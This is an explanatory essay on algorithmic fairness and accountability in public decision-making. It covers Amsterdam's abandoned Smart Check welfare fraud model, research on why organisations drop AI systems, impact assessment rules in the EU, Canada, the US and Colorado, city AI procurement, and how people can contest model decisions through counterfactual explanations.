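Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model as 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. But another common measure pointed the other way:

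false discovery rate = people wrongly flagged / everyone flagged

The share of flags that were mistaken was 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants and 39.6% for Dutch ones. The city could not equalise both measures, for the same reason that a court cannot get both kinds of equality from a risk tool. It chose to equalise the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The developers then retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not. This removed most of the gap between the two groups. They also tested the caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, that Smart Check treated people more equally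 than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at picking out applications to investigate.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city wanted it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off for flagging was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have prevented the excess investigations, but nobody has a clear explanation for why the bias reversed.

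The city judged the model more favorably, reporting that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. One difficulty was that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The journalists' figures are also limited, because privacy law forced them to rely on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. By both accounts, the city could not rule out that the model discriminated.

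Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, gave that reason for stopping the pilot in November 2023. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What each method contributed in Amsterdam

Explaining how the model worked contributed least to the decision. Because the city disclosed the model's inputs, the Participation Council could object to year of birth, and the journalists could work out how the model would score an imaginary applicant. But nationality and gender were not inputs, so nobody could have found the biases by examining the model. To discover them, investigators had to recheck applications and analysts had to compare the mistakes across groups.

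The alderman's reasons for acting came from testing. The retrained model also looked fair when tested on old applications but unfair on new ones, which showed that a good result can disappear within a year.

In discussion, people raised objections that no test could have produced and that would have remained even if Smart Check had made equally few mistakes in every group. The Participation Council asked whether a small amount of fraud justified profiling every applicant. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that it was legitimate to judge people's future behaviour from data about the past. He suggested that the city could build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who have not applied. Recipients and their advocates thought the real problems were the rising cost of living and officials' distrust of them.

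According to the city, citizen participation played a crucial role. The council changed the model's inputs, but the city kept going for 20 months after the council told it to stop. Elected members had little more influence. They heard about the pilot in the month it was due to start, and one, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing them rather than asking them. Discussion may still have affected the outcome indirectly. Groot Wassink said other parties would rightly have criticised him for a biased algorithm, and people who had warned of bias for two years had probably made that danger harder to ignore.

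A common complaint about consultation is that officials listen and then do what they had planned. Advocates who worked on the guidebook had seen agencies invite the community in and never follow up, so they asked for payment, several ways to take part and a report on what happened afterwards. A public record of objections helps because officials have to answer them, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a project. Advisory bodies are not secure either. In December 2023, within weeks of the end of the pilot, the mayor and aldermen proposed abolishing the Participation Council (City of Amsterdam, *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking*, 2024). The proposal may have had nothing to do with Smart Check.

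Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thinks the council would never have approved the model, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. If he is right, consulting them revealed little about this particular model. But the council's objection to age was specific enough for developers to act on, and anyone could assess its argument about proportion. Its distrust was also not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which offering benefit recipients a right to appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. A city that expects recipients to live with a system has a reason to care about that rejection, even if it thinks they are mistaken.

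The other serious objection is that discussion can block useful tools. De Koning and colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve Smart Check. Instead, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that going back to them was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replies that the council had always said the old process was discriminatory. Both are right. If the city had stopped the project in March 2022, it would probably never have measured the caseworkers' bias. It could now use that measurement to improve their work without a model, but it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject.

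### Why organisations give up on models

Smart Check is unusual because the city stopped it after a short trial. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, 16 of them outside the United States. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, mostly after they were in use. The researchers found six recurring phases. Someone discovers a harm, gathers evidence and spreads the word. Critics and owners then argue, somebody makes a decision, and the system may be shut down. Phases can repeat, and a campaign can stall at any of them.

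In Arkansas, an algorithm called RUGS cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received. Nobody in the state government could tell a recipient why their hours had fallen. Ending the algorithm's use took three years of work by the people affected, lawyers and journalists, and finally a court ruling. Explanation mattered here mostly because it was missing, since a government that can't give reasons for a cut is in a poor position to defend it.

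Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documents, so the 24 abandoned algorithms don't show that campaigns succeed 60% of the time. They would have missed a project that a manager quietly dropped after one meeting, and if early discussion works, many of its successes will be like that.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, tried to find them. They first searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and identified 91 abandoned systems. Organisations had abandoned 77 of these (85%) after deployment and only about 5% at the proposal stage. Chappidi and Singh then surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI. From 28 usable responses they collected 12 abandoned systems and 5 that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't. The reasons in the two sets of cases are very different:

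| Factor | Public incidents (91) | Survey cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, critics or others | 45 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Problems during development | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, skills or computing power | 4 | 9 |

(The paper's text gives different counts for four of the factors in the public incidents.) The contrast partly results from where Chappidi and Singh looked. A database of controversies will contain systems that caused ethical trouble in public, and 28 volunteers from professional networks can't represent the industry. Still, the survey suggests that organisations often drop projects early for ordinary reasons, such as poor data or lack of money.

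Early discussion is still useful because it can bring out ordinary problems too. One respondent's team wanted to identify fishing operations with a high risk of labour abuse, but abandoned the project while still working out what a model could predict, partly because it could not measure the target. Another team developed a system to predict criminality before abandoning it. Two other respondents had trouble obtaining correct labels but gave up only at the training stage. Most respondents said their organisations had no set process for deciding whether to go ahead.

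A discussion may also start too late because a funder, client or senior manager has already chosen AI. One respondent warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Staff in that position need more than good questions. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a critique of AI ethics toolkits, recommends that toolkits help staff make their case to leaders, ask for time and money, and act together. Chappidi and Singh add that cost may persuade managers whom ethical arguments don't. For example, Stanford publicly cited the cost of maintaining Alpaca, a language model that critics linked to misinformation, when it withdrew the model. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that outside requirements to document early discussions could also help, which is a matter for legislation.

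Abandoned projects also come back. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it, and many of Chappidi and Singh's respondents expected their organisations to return to projects they had dropped. Whoever revives a proposal should be able to find out why their predecessors rejected it and what would have to change. A written report like the guidebook's would help even if nobody outside the agency read it.

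### How to test whether discussion helps

The Participation Council opposed Smart Check, which then did badly. This is weak evidence for the council's judgment, because a group that opposed every model would sometimes be right. The guidebook's criteria for success are that staff communicate better, identify the resources they need, put social and ethical questions first, and design tools to fit people's work. An agency might improve on all four and still choose bad tools.

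A better test would count mistakes in both directions. Researchers could collect descriptions of past proposals whose results are known, remove the names, and assign them at random to different kinds of review. Suppose there are 100 proposals, of which 30 turned out to be unsuitable. The results below are invented:

| Type of review | Unsuitable proposals stopped (of 30) | Suitable proposals stopped (of 70) |
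|---|---|---|
| Managers only | 6 | 7 |
| Structured discussion | 18 | 14 |
| Rejecting everything | 30 | 70 |

Structured discussion keeps out 12 more bad tools than the managers do but loses 7 more good ones. If M is the average harm of a bad tool and B the average benefit of a good one, it is an improvement when

12 × M > 7 × B

The researchers could also compare staff-only groups with groups that include the people affected, to see whether they catch different problems. They would have to choose the proposals carefully, because people may disagree about which ones were unsuitable. For example, a version of Smart Check with equal error rates would have satisfied de Koning but not the Participation Council. Cases like MiDAS, which failed by its owner's standards, would be safer choices for the study.

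In a test on old proposals, nobody is under pressure from a funder. To include that pressure, researchers could follow real agencies as they adopt a process like the guidebook's at different times, in random order, and record every proposal from its first meeting. Some groups could have the power to send a proposal back, while others could only advise. The researchers would not learn how rejected tools would have worked, just as a lender does not learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. To find out, they could build a random sample of the rejected tools and run them on real cases without letting anyone act on the results, much as Amsterdam did in May 2022. Such trials would be expensive and would show only whether a tool predicted its target accurately and fairly. Good results would not prove a group wrong if it had rejected the tool because it thought the agency should not make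 the prediction at all.

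## Whether laws and impact assessments examine the purpose of a model

Several governments now call for impact assessments, which are documented reviews of a system's purpose, effects and sometimes alternatives. An organisation usually completes the assessment before it uses the system. Such rules could require the organisation to show that its model addresses the right question, but they mostly require it to describe the model, its risks and its safeguards.

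### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, including many that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or welfare benefits. Most of these duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. (The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.) The provider has to manage the risks of using the system for that purpose and of foreseeable misuse, test the system against measures that suit the purpose, and supply instructions that state the purpose and the system's accuracy.

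Such instructions help a buyer judge whether a product suits a job. But the provider chooses the purpose, and nobody has to show that it is the right one. If the Act had covered the hospital algorithm, and its developers had declared that its purpose was to predict costs, their data, tests and instructions would all have matched that purpose. The mistake would have come later, when hospitals used the scores to find their sickest patients.

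The developers would have had to justify more if they had declared that the algorithm finds patients with the greatest health needs. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also assess whether the data are suitable and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. An inspector could therefore ask why the developers had treated costs as a measure of need. This comes close to requiring construct validity, although the article sets no standard for how much evidence an assumption needs.

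Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers. According to *Article 27*, on the European Commission's site, they have to describe:

- the process in which they will use the system
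- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how staff will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain

Amsterdam could have given good answers to all six questions for Smart Check, its welfare model. But the form has no obvious place for the Participation Council's objection that a little fraud didn't justify profiling every applicant. The article doesn't require an organisation to compare the system with other ways of doing the job or to consult the people affected, though the Act's preamble suggests that it could. The organisation sends its results to the national authority that enforces the Act but doesn't have to wait for approval.

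None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

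Other parts of the Act do apply in December 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* lists the bans on certain practices, the obligations for general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties. The bans are the part of the Act that deals most directly with purpose. For example, nobody may use AI to predict, solely from a profile of a person, whether that person will commit a crime. This ban applies even if a developer shows that the predictions are accurate or explains how the model makes them. But the bans cover only a few purposes that legislators considered unacceptable, and most disputes are about legal purposes.

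### Rules outside the EU

Canada's federal government comes closer to asking whether a department needs a model at all. Under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it uses a system to make or support administrative decisions, and must publish the results. In the questionnaire, the department explains why it wants to automate the decision, which needs this will meet, whether it considered alternatives without automation, and why it preferred automation.

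The answers produce an impact score, a percentage that places the system in one of four levels. Departments that earn at least 80% of the available points for safeguards get 15% off the impact score. Suppose a system scores 55%, which puts it in level III (51% to 75%). With good safeguards, the calculation becomes:

0.85 × 55% ≈ 47%

The system is now in level II (26% to 50%). As first issued, the directive required approval from a department's most senior official at level III and from a committee of ministers at level IV, but neither at level II. This makes sense if the aim is to match oversight to risk. But a department can reduce a system's risk without making its target more suitable, and a weak answer about alternatives does not by itself stop a project.

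In the United States, OMB, the White House's budget office, issued a memo in April 2025 on federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects. As Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains, agencies must document the intended purpose and expected benefit of such a system and analyse its data and capability. They must also test it in realistic conditions before using it. An agency without access to the code, model or data can test the system with its own queries or give the supplier test cases to run, so it can meet the testing requirement without an explanation of how the model works.

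The memo also requires an agency to stop using a system if it can't properly reduce the system's risks. However, the agency applies this rule to itself and can waive some requirements. National Law Review adds that the agency must publish its waivers with a justification, so outsiders can at least see when it has made an exception.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required annual impact assessments covering the purpose and benefits of high-risk systems, but the state replaced it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops these assessments and a general duty of care but keeps duties to disclose information and maintain records. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused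 on Transparency* (2026).

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has the most thorough method but the least power to impose it. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposes a four-part process. A project team first answers questions about the system and its setting, and software turns the answers into a report on the risks that need attention. The team also works out whom the system could affect and how to involve them. The team and these people assess possible harms together and plan how to prevent them. Finally, the team writes an assurance case, a structured argument that the evidence supports its claims about the system.

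Under the proposal, planning also includes asking whether an AI system is the right approach. The shorter method that the Council's AI committee adopted in 2024 keeps an early check on whether AI is appropriate, but it is guidance, and governments can meet their obligations in other ways.

| Instrument | Must someone state the problem? | Consider alternatives without AI? | Defend the target variable? | Hear affected people? | Can anyone stop the project? |
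|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The provider states an intended purpose | No | Partly, as an assumption about the data | Optional | Authorities can act against a system but rarely approve it first |
| Canada's directive | Yes | The department says whether it did | Not directly | The department says whom it consulted | Senior officials or ministers, at higher impact levels |
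| US memo of April 2025 | The agency states a purpose and expected benefit | Only as part of judging the benefit | Only through analysis of the data | Yes, where appropriate | The agency itself, which must stop if it can't manage the risks |
| Council of Europe method | Yes | Yes | Only if the team makes it one of its claims | Yes | No outside body |
| Colorado's new law (from January 2027) | No impact assessment | No | No | Individuals, about decisions on them | The attorney general can seek penalties |

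The rules in the table are weakest on target variables. A public body could follow any of them and describe its purpose honestly without explaining why the recorded outcome is good evidence of what it wants to know.

### How American cities buy AI

A rule's requirements also matter less if organisations can decide that the rule doesn't apply to them. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for race and gender bias. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024, they found audits from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their tools fall under the law, so these numbers don't prove that the others broke it. But outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rule.

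Public bodies buy many of their models, so their purchasing rules can matter as much as laws about AI. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). Five of the cities could not build their own AI. In a formal purchase, a city publishes its requirements, companies send proposals, and staff score them. One city's staff gave each proposal between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications.

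Cities had designed these procedures for ordinary software, which buyers usually assume does what its programmers intended. Reviewers checked security, ease of use and compatibility with other systems. They did not typically ask whether a model was valid or whether its training data resembled the people it would be used on. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the possibility of wrong answers with the supplier.

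Many purchases skipped even this review because employees could often buy a cheap tool with a city payment card, accept a free one or join another government's contract. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI in these ways. They rely on what employees told them rather than a count of purchases. They also found the cities through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. The gap exists whatever the exact share, and a spending threshold is a poor guide to risk because even a free tool can affect decisions about thousands of people.

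Suppliers often refused to answer questions. Some withheld error rates for different groups or called basic performance information a trade secret. The answers they did give didn't always help. A privacy specialist whose department asked for a statistical measure of accuracy wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Nobody can answer that without knowing what the city wants to use the model for and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

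Three of the cities had set up separate reviews for AI, which could also cover free and cheap tools. Reviewers' influence depended on their authority. In one city where purchases needed their approval, an official rejected a product because the supplier would not share basic performance figures. In others, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead although suppliers had failed to meet the city's standards. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could try some products, so they learned about problems when the contracts were harder to leave. One city found that its contract entitled it to only five phone calls for support.

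### Assessment by outsiders

A city without the necessary expertise could ask an independent assessor for help. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for such assessments. The term "assurance" comes from accounting, where it covers how a company produces its records as well as the records themselves. Assessors interview everyone from the leaders who ordered a system to the people it affects, and collect the system's data, code and documents. They then rate each stage of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

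They first rate the choice of problem, including whether AI would improve on current practice. If current practice is better than the system on every relevant organisational measure, the system gets the lowest rating for how well it fits the organisation. They then rate how the team turned the organisation's needs into a technical task, such as a hospital's choice between predicting costs and predicting illness. The assessment covers most of what the legal instruments leave out.

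Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. One labelled business documents for a large company, and the other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people who had worked on or used these systems. A leader at the company said the document project came from the "aggressiveness of [the] business to show that they're doing something" with AI. A designer there described "building something that no one was asking for". The company could not have learned this from an explanation of how the model chose its labels, but it might have learned it from a few early conversations with the intended users.

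The trials show that interviews can uncover a badly chosen purpose. They provide less evidence that assurance prevents one, because the company had already shut down the document system. Kim and colleagues also collected no data or performance results from either system, and interviewed nobody who needed housing. Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance thought the prototype was largely sound, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation. One couldn't "fathom any organization" they had worked with volunteering for such an assessment. Since money and willingness are limited, Kim and colleagues suggest assessing a system while its purpose is still under discussion, when changes cost least.

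### Judging a model that has no single purpose

Assurance is harder when the model wasn't built for one job. One of the experts thought the prototype was less suitable for general-purpose AI. The developer of a chatbot can describe what it does well and badly, but customers will use it for thousands of purposes, so somebody closer to each use, rather than the developer, has to judge whether it is fit for that purpose.

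The AI Act gives much of this work to whoever turns a general-purpose model into a tool for a particular job. Developers of general-purpose models must explain the models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them. A company that then sells a hiring tool states the tool's intended purpose and becomes its provider. If an employer uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties, once those duties apply.

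This division is reasonable in one respect, because the employer knows what the job involves and can check whether the ranking picks out people who do it well. But the employer may know little about the model's training data or its errors. The original provider must normally cooperate, and the 2026 amendments add fines for not cooperating. However, it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put this ban in its terms, and the exemption applies even if customers ignore the ban.

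The European Union also splits responsibility for enforcement. With some exceptions, its AI Office supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. National authorities generally supervise the rest. An employer that misuses another company's chatbot therefore usually answers to a national authority, while the AI Office oversees the chatbot's developer.

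Sometimes nobody decides on a model's purpose. Johnson and colleagues note that government employees have begun using tools like ChatGPT for everyday work, including child welfare cases. A caseworker who pastes a family's file into a chatbot and asks how worrying it looks is using the chatbot as a risk assessment tool. No one has written down what it should predict, and there may be no purchase for a reviewer to examine. An agency can't assess every such use beforehand, but it can decide which tasks staff may not give to a chatbot, test the ones it allows on its own past cases, and require a full review before any of them becomes routine.

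Laws can also hold developers responsible for what people can foreseeably do with a system, whatever its stated purpose. The AI Act's ban on making sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, does this. It covers systems intended for this use, as well as other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. An organisation that uses a system breaks the ban only if it makes such images with it.

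This works because the images are harmful wherever someone makes them. But the same chatbot might rank job applications badly and entries in an office baking contest well enough, so a developer can't prevent the bad use by blocking one kind of output. The employer still has to find out whether the ranking is suitable for hiring.

### Paperwork and public records

Critics of impact assessments think organisations will treat them as a formality. The people who complete an assessment often want the project to go ahead, and if a rule requires only a description, they can satisfy it with a reassuring one. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations could use even independent assurance to look responsible without changing anything. Longer forms don't solve this. The proposal by Leslie and colleagues runs to more than 300 pages, and a small agency might spend so long on the templates that it has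 little time left to question the project.

Defenders reply that an imperfect assessment still creates a record that others can challenge, as pupils in England did with the published grading formula. An agency that has written down why it chose a target also finds it harder to invent a better reason later. This argument depends on outsiders' access to the record. Canada publishes the results of its assessments. In the EU, the full assessment goes to the national authority, and public bodies must enter a summary in a mostly public database. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request the documents from the authority when they need them for their work.

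The record must also make claims that can be tested. A hospital might write that it used "high-quality data appropriate to the purpose", which gives a critic almost nothing to test. If it writes that patients with higher costs are sicker, and that this holds equally for Black and white patients, a researcher with access to its records can check both claims, as Obermeyer's team did. The assurance case that Leslie and colleagues propose suits this well because it sets out each claim beside its evidence. Their examples of goals include safety, fairness and accountability. An agency would need to add the goal that the quantity its model predicts is a good measure of what the agency wants to know.

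## Whether people can contest a model or only its decisions about them

If a hospital writes down why it treats costs as a measure of illness, others can test its reasoning. But a failed test changes nothing unless somebody has a duty to act on it. Most procedures for raising a challenge start from a decision about one person, and usually the most that person can win is a review of that decision.

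Huang and Grote separate three purposes that an explanation might serve: justification of use, recourse and contestability. Justification of use concerns everyone an organisation applies its model to, while the other two concern one person. Recourse helps that person get a better decision next time. They define contestability as providing information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that an organisation revoke a decision it has already made, which includes reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again. The information has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but may not be enough to overturn the decision.

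Alfrink and colleagues use the word more broadly. In their framework, which *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) summarises, contestable AI is "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle". People could therefore dispute a system while developers were designing it, and outsiders could examine it later. When *Contestable Camera Cars* appeared, nobody had validated the framework, and the framework gave practitioners few examples to follow. Huang and Grote prefer the narrow sense because a person disputing one refusal needs different information from a person disputing the whole model. Their definition is easier to turn into a procedure, but someone who has only that procedure can win an appeal without changing the model.

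Many organisations seem to think of contestability as a way to challenge a model's decisions, not the model itself. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics and found that most treated contestability as something like an appeal after a decision. Respondents also wanted the government to settle what people can contest.

### What recourse takes for granted

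Someone who wants recourse accepts the decision and asks how to get a different one. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have led to an interview. The advice has to concern something the applicant can change, which rules out age.

Advice can mislead even when the changes it lists are possible, because inputs affect one another. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she needs $10,000 more income and $5,000 more in savings. If she saves half of any raise, a job that pays $10,000 more will let her meet both requirements within a year, but the bank's advice makes them look like separate tasks. Some researchers therefore want recourse advice to recommend actions, based on a model of what causes what, instead of listing the inputs that need to change.

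Recourse is valuable because people can plan their lives only if they know roughly how institutions will treat them. But it leaves the applicant to make the changes, which is unfair if the bank was wrong. An applicant who contests a decision suspects that the bank was wrong, and the bank may have reasons not to help her find out whether it was.

### Three people with grounds for complaint

Huang and Grote use three cases to examine how far counterfactual explanations help.

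Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and an algorithm that used personality tests rejected him. He has no case unless he would have got an interview with a better test score. That counterfactual is not enough by itself, because he also has to show that his illness lowered his score and that it was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. A counterfactual about race could be enough by itself. If an applicant learned that he would have got an interview had he been white, that would be evidence of discrimination against him, even if the model's error rates were equal across racial groups.

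In a hypothetical case, a hospital's model, which is 95% accurate, predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The link between vegan diets and fatigue is reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. He can argue that the link doesn't apply to him and that he is probably among the 5% the model gets wrong.

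The counterfactual gives him a good reason to ask for a review, if he knows enough medicine to see why it matters. It is a weaker reason to reverse the prediction, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, and the prediction of his risk may therefore be correct even though the model based it on the wrong reason.

Aisha, also invented, applies for a mortgage. The bank's system refuses her because the debt-to-income ratio on her file is too high, but that figure is wrong. If the bank happens to tell her what ratio would have been low enough, she can work out that hers already qualifies. If it tells her instead that a larger deposit would have been enough, she learns nothing about the error. The bank could avoid the problem by showing her the record and asking whether it is correct.

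### Why the useful counterfactual may never arrive

Behm might also have got an interview with more work experience, or with a doctorate. A refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and the organisation must choose which to give. Developers often choose the smallest change that flips the result, but "smallest" depends on how they compare a year of experience with, say, a different race. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, for whom the smallest change is one more year of experience, though he would also have got the job if he were white. They argue that he should be able to use the fact about race, no matter how large a change the developers consider it.

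The counterfactuals that help with recourse are mostly useless for contesting a decision. Recourse depends on features people can change, but complaints of discrimination usually concern features they can't, such as age or race. A company that sends every rejected applicant helpful advice may therefore never send anyone evidence of discrimination. It may also deliberately choose a harmless counterfactual, which Sullivan and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

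A rule that companies must disclose every suspicious counterfactual would take a lot of work to follow. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to check combinations of features as well as each feature alone. Even if each feature has one alternative value, three features need 7 checks and ten need more than 1,000.

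Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Behm could ask about the personality test and then about race, without waiting for the employer to pick a counterfactual. The limit matters because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. But a person with five queries can easily waste them, and Behm might not have realised that his illness had anything to do with the test. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers who know the law, the subject and some statistics to help people decide what to ask.

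This is a sensible answer to explanation hacking, because it takes the choice of counterfactual away from the organisation. It also removes much of the original appeal of counterfactuals, that they take few resources and need no expert. Huang and Grote accept this and leave open how much of a burden is tolerable. They also assume that no human makes the final decision. If one does, the applicant also has to find out how that person used the model's output.

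### When a decision is wrong by the bank's own standard

Huang and Grote require only enough evidence for a review. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what should make an organisation reverse a decision, given what it says it wants. For a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay, they distinguish three decisions:

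normatively correct decision: lend if y = 1

epistemically correct decision: lend if p(x) > τ

actual decision: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Her true details are x, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those details repays. The bank has only the details on file, x̃, and its model's estimate of that probability, p̂. The threshold τ is how sure the bank wants to be before it lends.

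Suppose τ is 0.70. If 80% of people with an applicant's details repay, the epistemically correct decision is to lend. If the applicant then loses her job and defaults, the normatively correct decision was to refuse, although the bank made no mistake with the information it had.

From these definitions Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top:

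| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would repay | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose true details put her above the threshold | Incorrect data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her or someone similar | A counterfactual that conflicts with a sound intuition |
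| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for her or someone similar | A LIME weight that points the wrong way |

They prove that common explanation methods, even with correct human intuitions, reach only the lower two levels. In one example, they trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. It refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. This looks absurd, since a larger loan should be harder to get.

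It still doesn't show that the applicant deserved the loan. In a simplified case adapted from one of their proofs, a bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repayment is above 50%. One applicant's true chance is 20%, but the model estimates 40%, so the bank refuses her. Someone who earns slightly more has a true chance of 26%, but the model estimates 52%, so the bank accepts him. She is right that the bank should have treated them alike, but its mistake was lending to him.

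A better objection to the German model was that it was slightly less accurate than lending to everybody would have been. It classified 68% of the test cases correctly, while 70% of the applicants in the data were good risks. That is a reason to withdraw the model, but an applicant who received only the counterfactual would not learn this.

### Three kinds of evidence that could reverse a refusal

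Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can do more. An applicant might, to use invented numbers, score 0.60 at a bank with a threshold of 0.70.

The first kind is disagreement among equally good models. The bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying choices such as the random starting point, and all do about equally well in tests. Sixty would refuse her and 40 would accept her. If she ought to get the loan, 60 models are wrong about her. If she ought not to, 40 are. Either way:

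chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(0.60, 0.40) = 0.40

Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell applicants when models disagree about them. An applicant refused by 60 of 100 models would learn that her result depended heavily on which model the bank picked. This doesn't mean her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. If she is a bad risk, the 40 models that would accept her are wrong and the bank's model is right. Even if all 100 models agree, they may all make the same mistake because they were trained on the same distorted records.

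The case is simpler when the data are wrong. Suppose the bank's file lists a $9,000 debt that she has paid off. She asks the bank to rerun the model without the debt, and her score rises to 0.74. If the model is right about people with her true details, the bank should have lent to her, and the bank can hardly deny that the model is right while still using it. To make this argument, she needs to see her file and test corrected values.

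She might also have relevant facts that the model doesn't consider, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. Suppose that of every 100 applicants with her details, 60 repay, so her score of 0.60 is accurate. Twenty of the 100 have a signed offer of a permanent job:

with a job offer: 18 of 20 repay = 0.90

without one: 42 of 80 repay ≈ 0.53

If she has a job offer, her chance of repaying is well above the threshold. In practice the bank has no such figures, because it never collected data on job offers. She therefore has to persuade an employee, whom the bank must pay to hear her case, that the offer matters.

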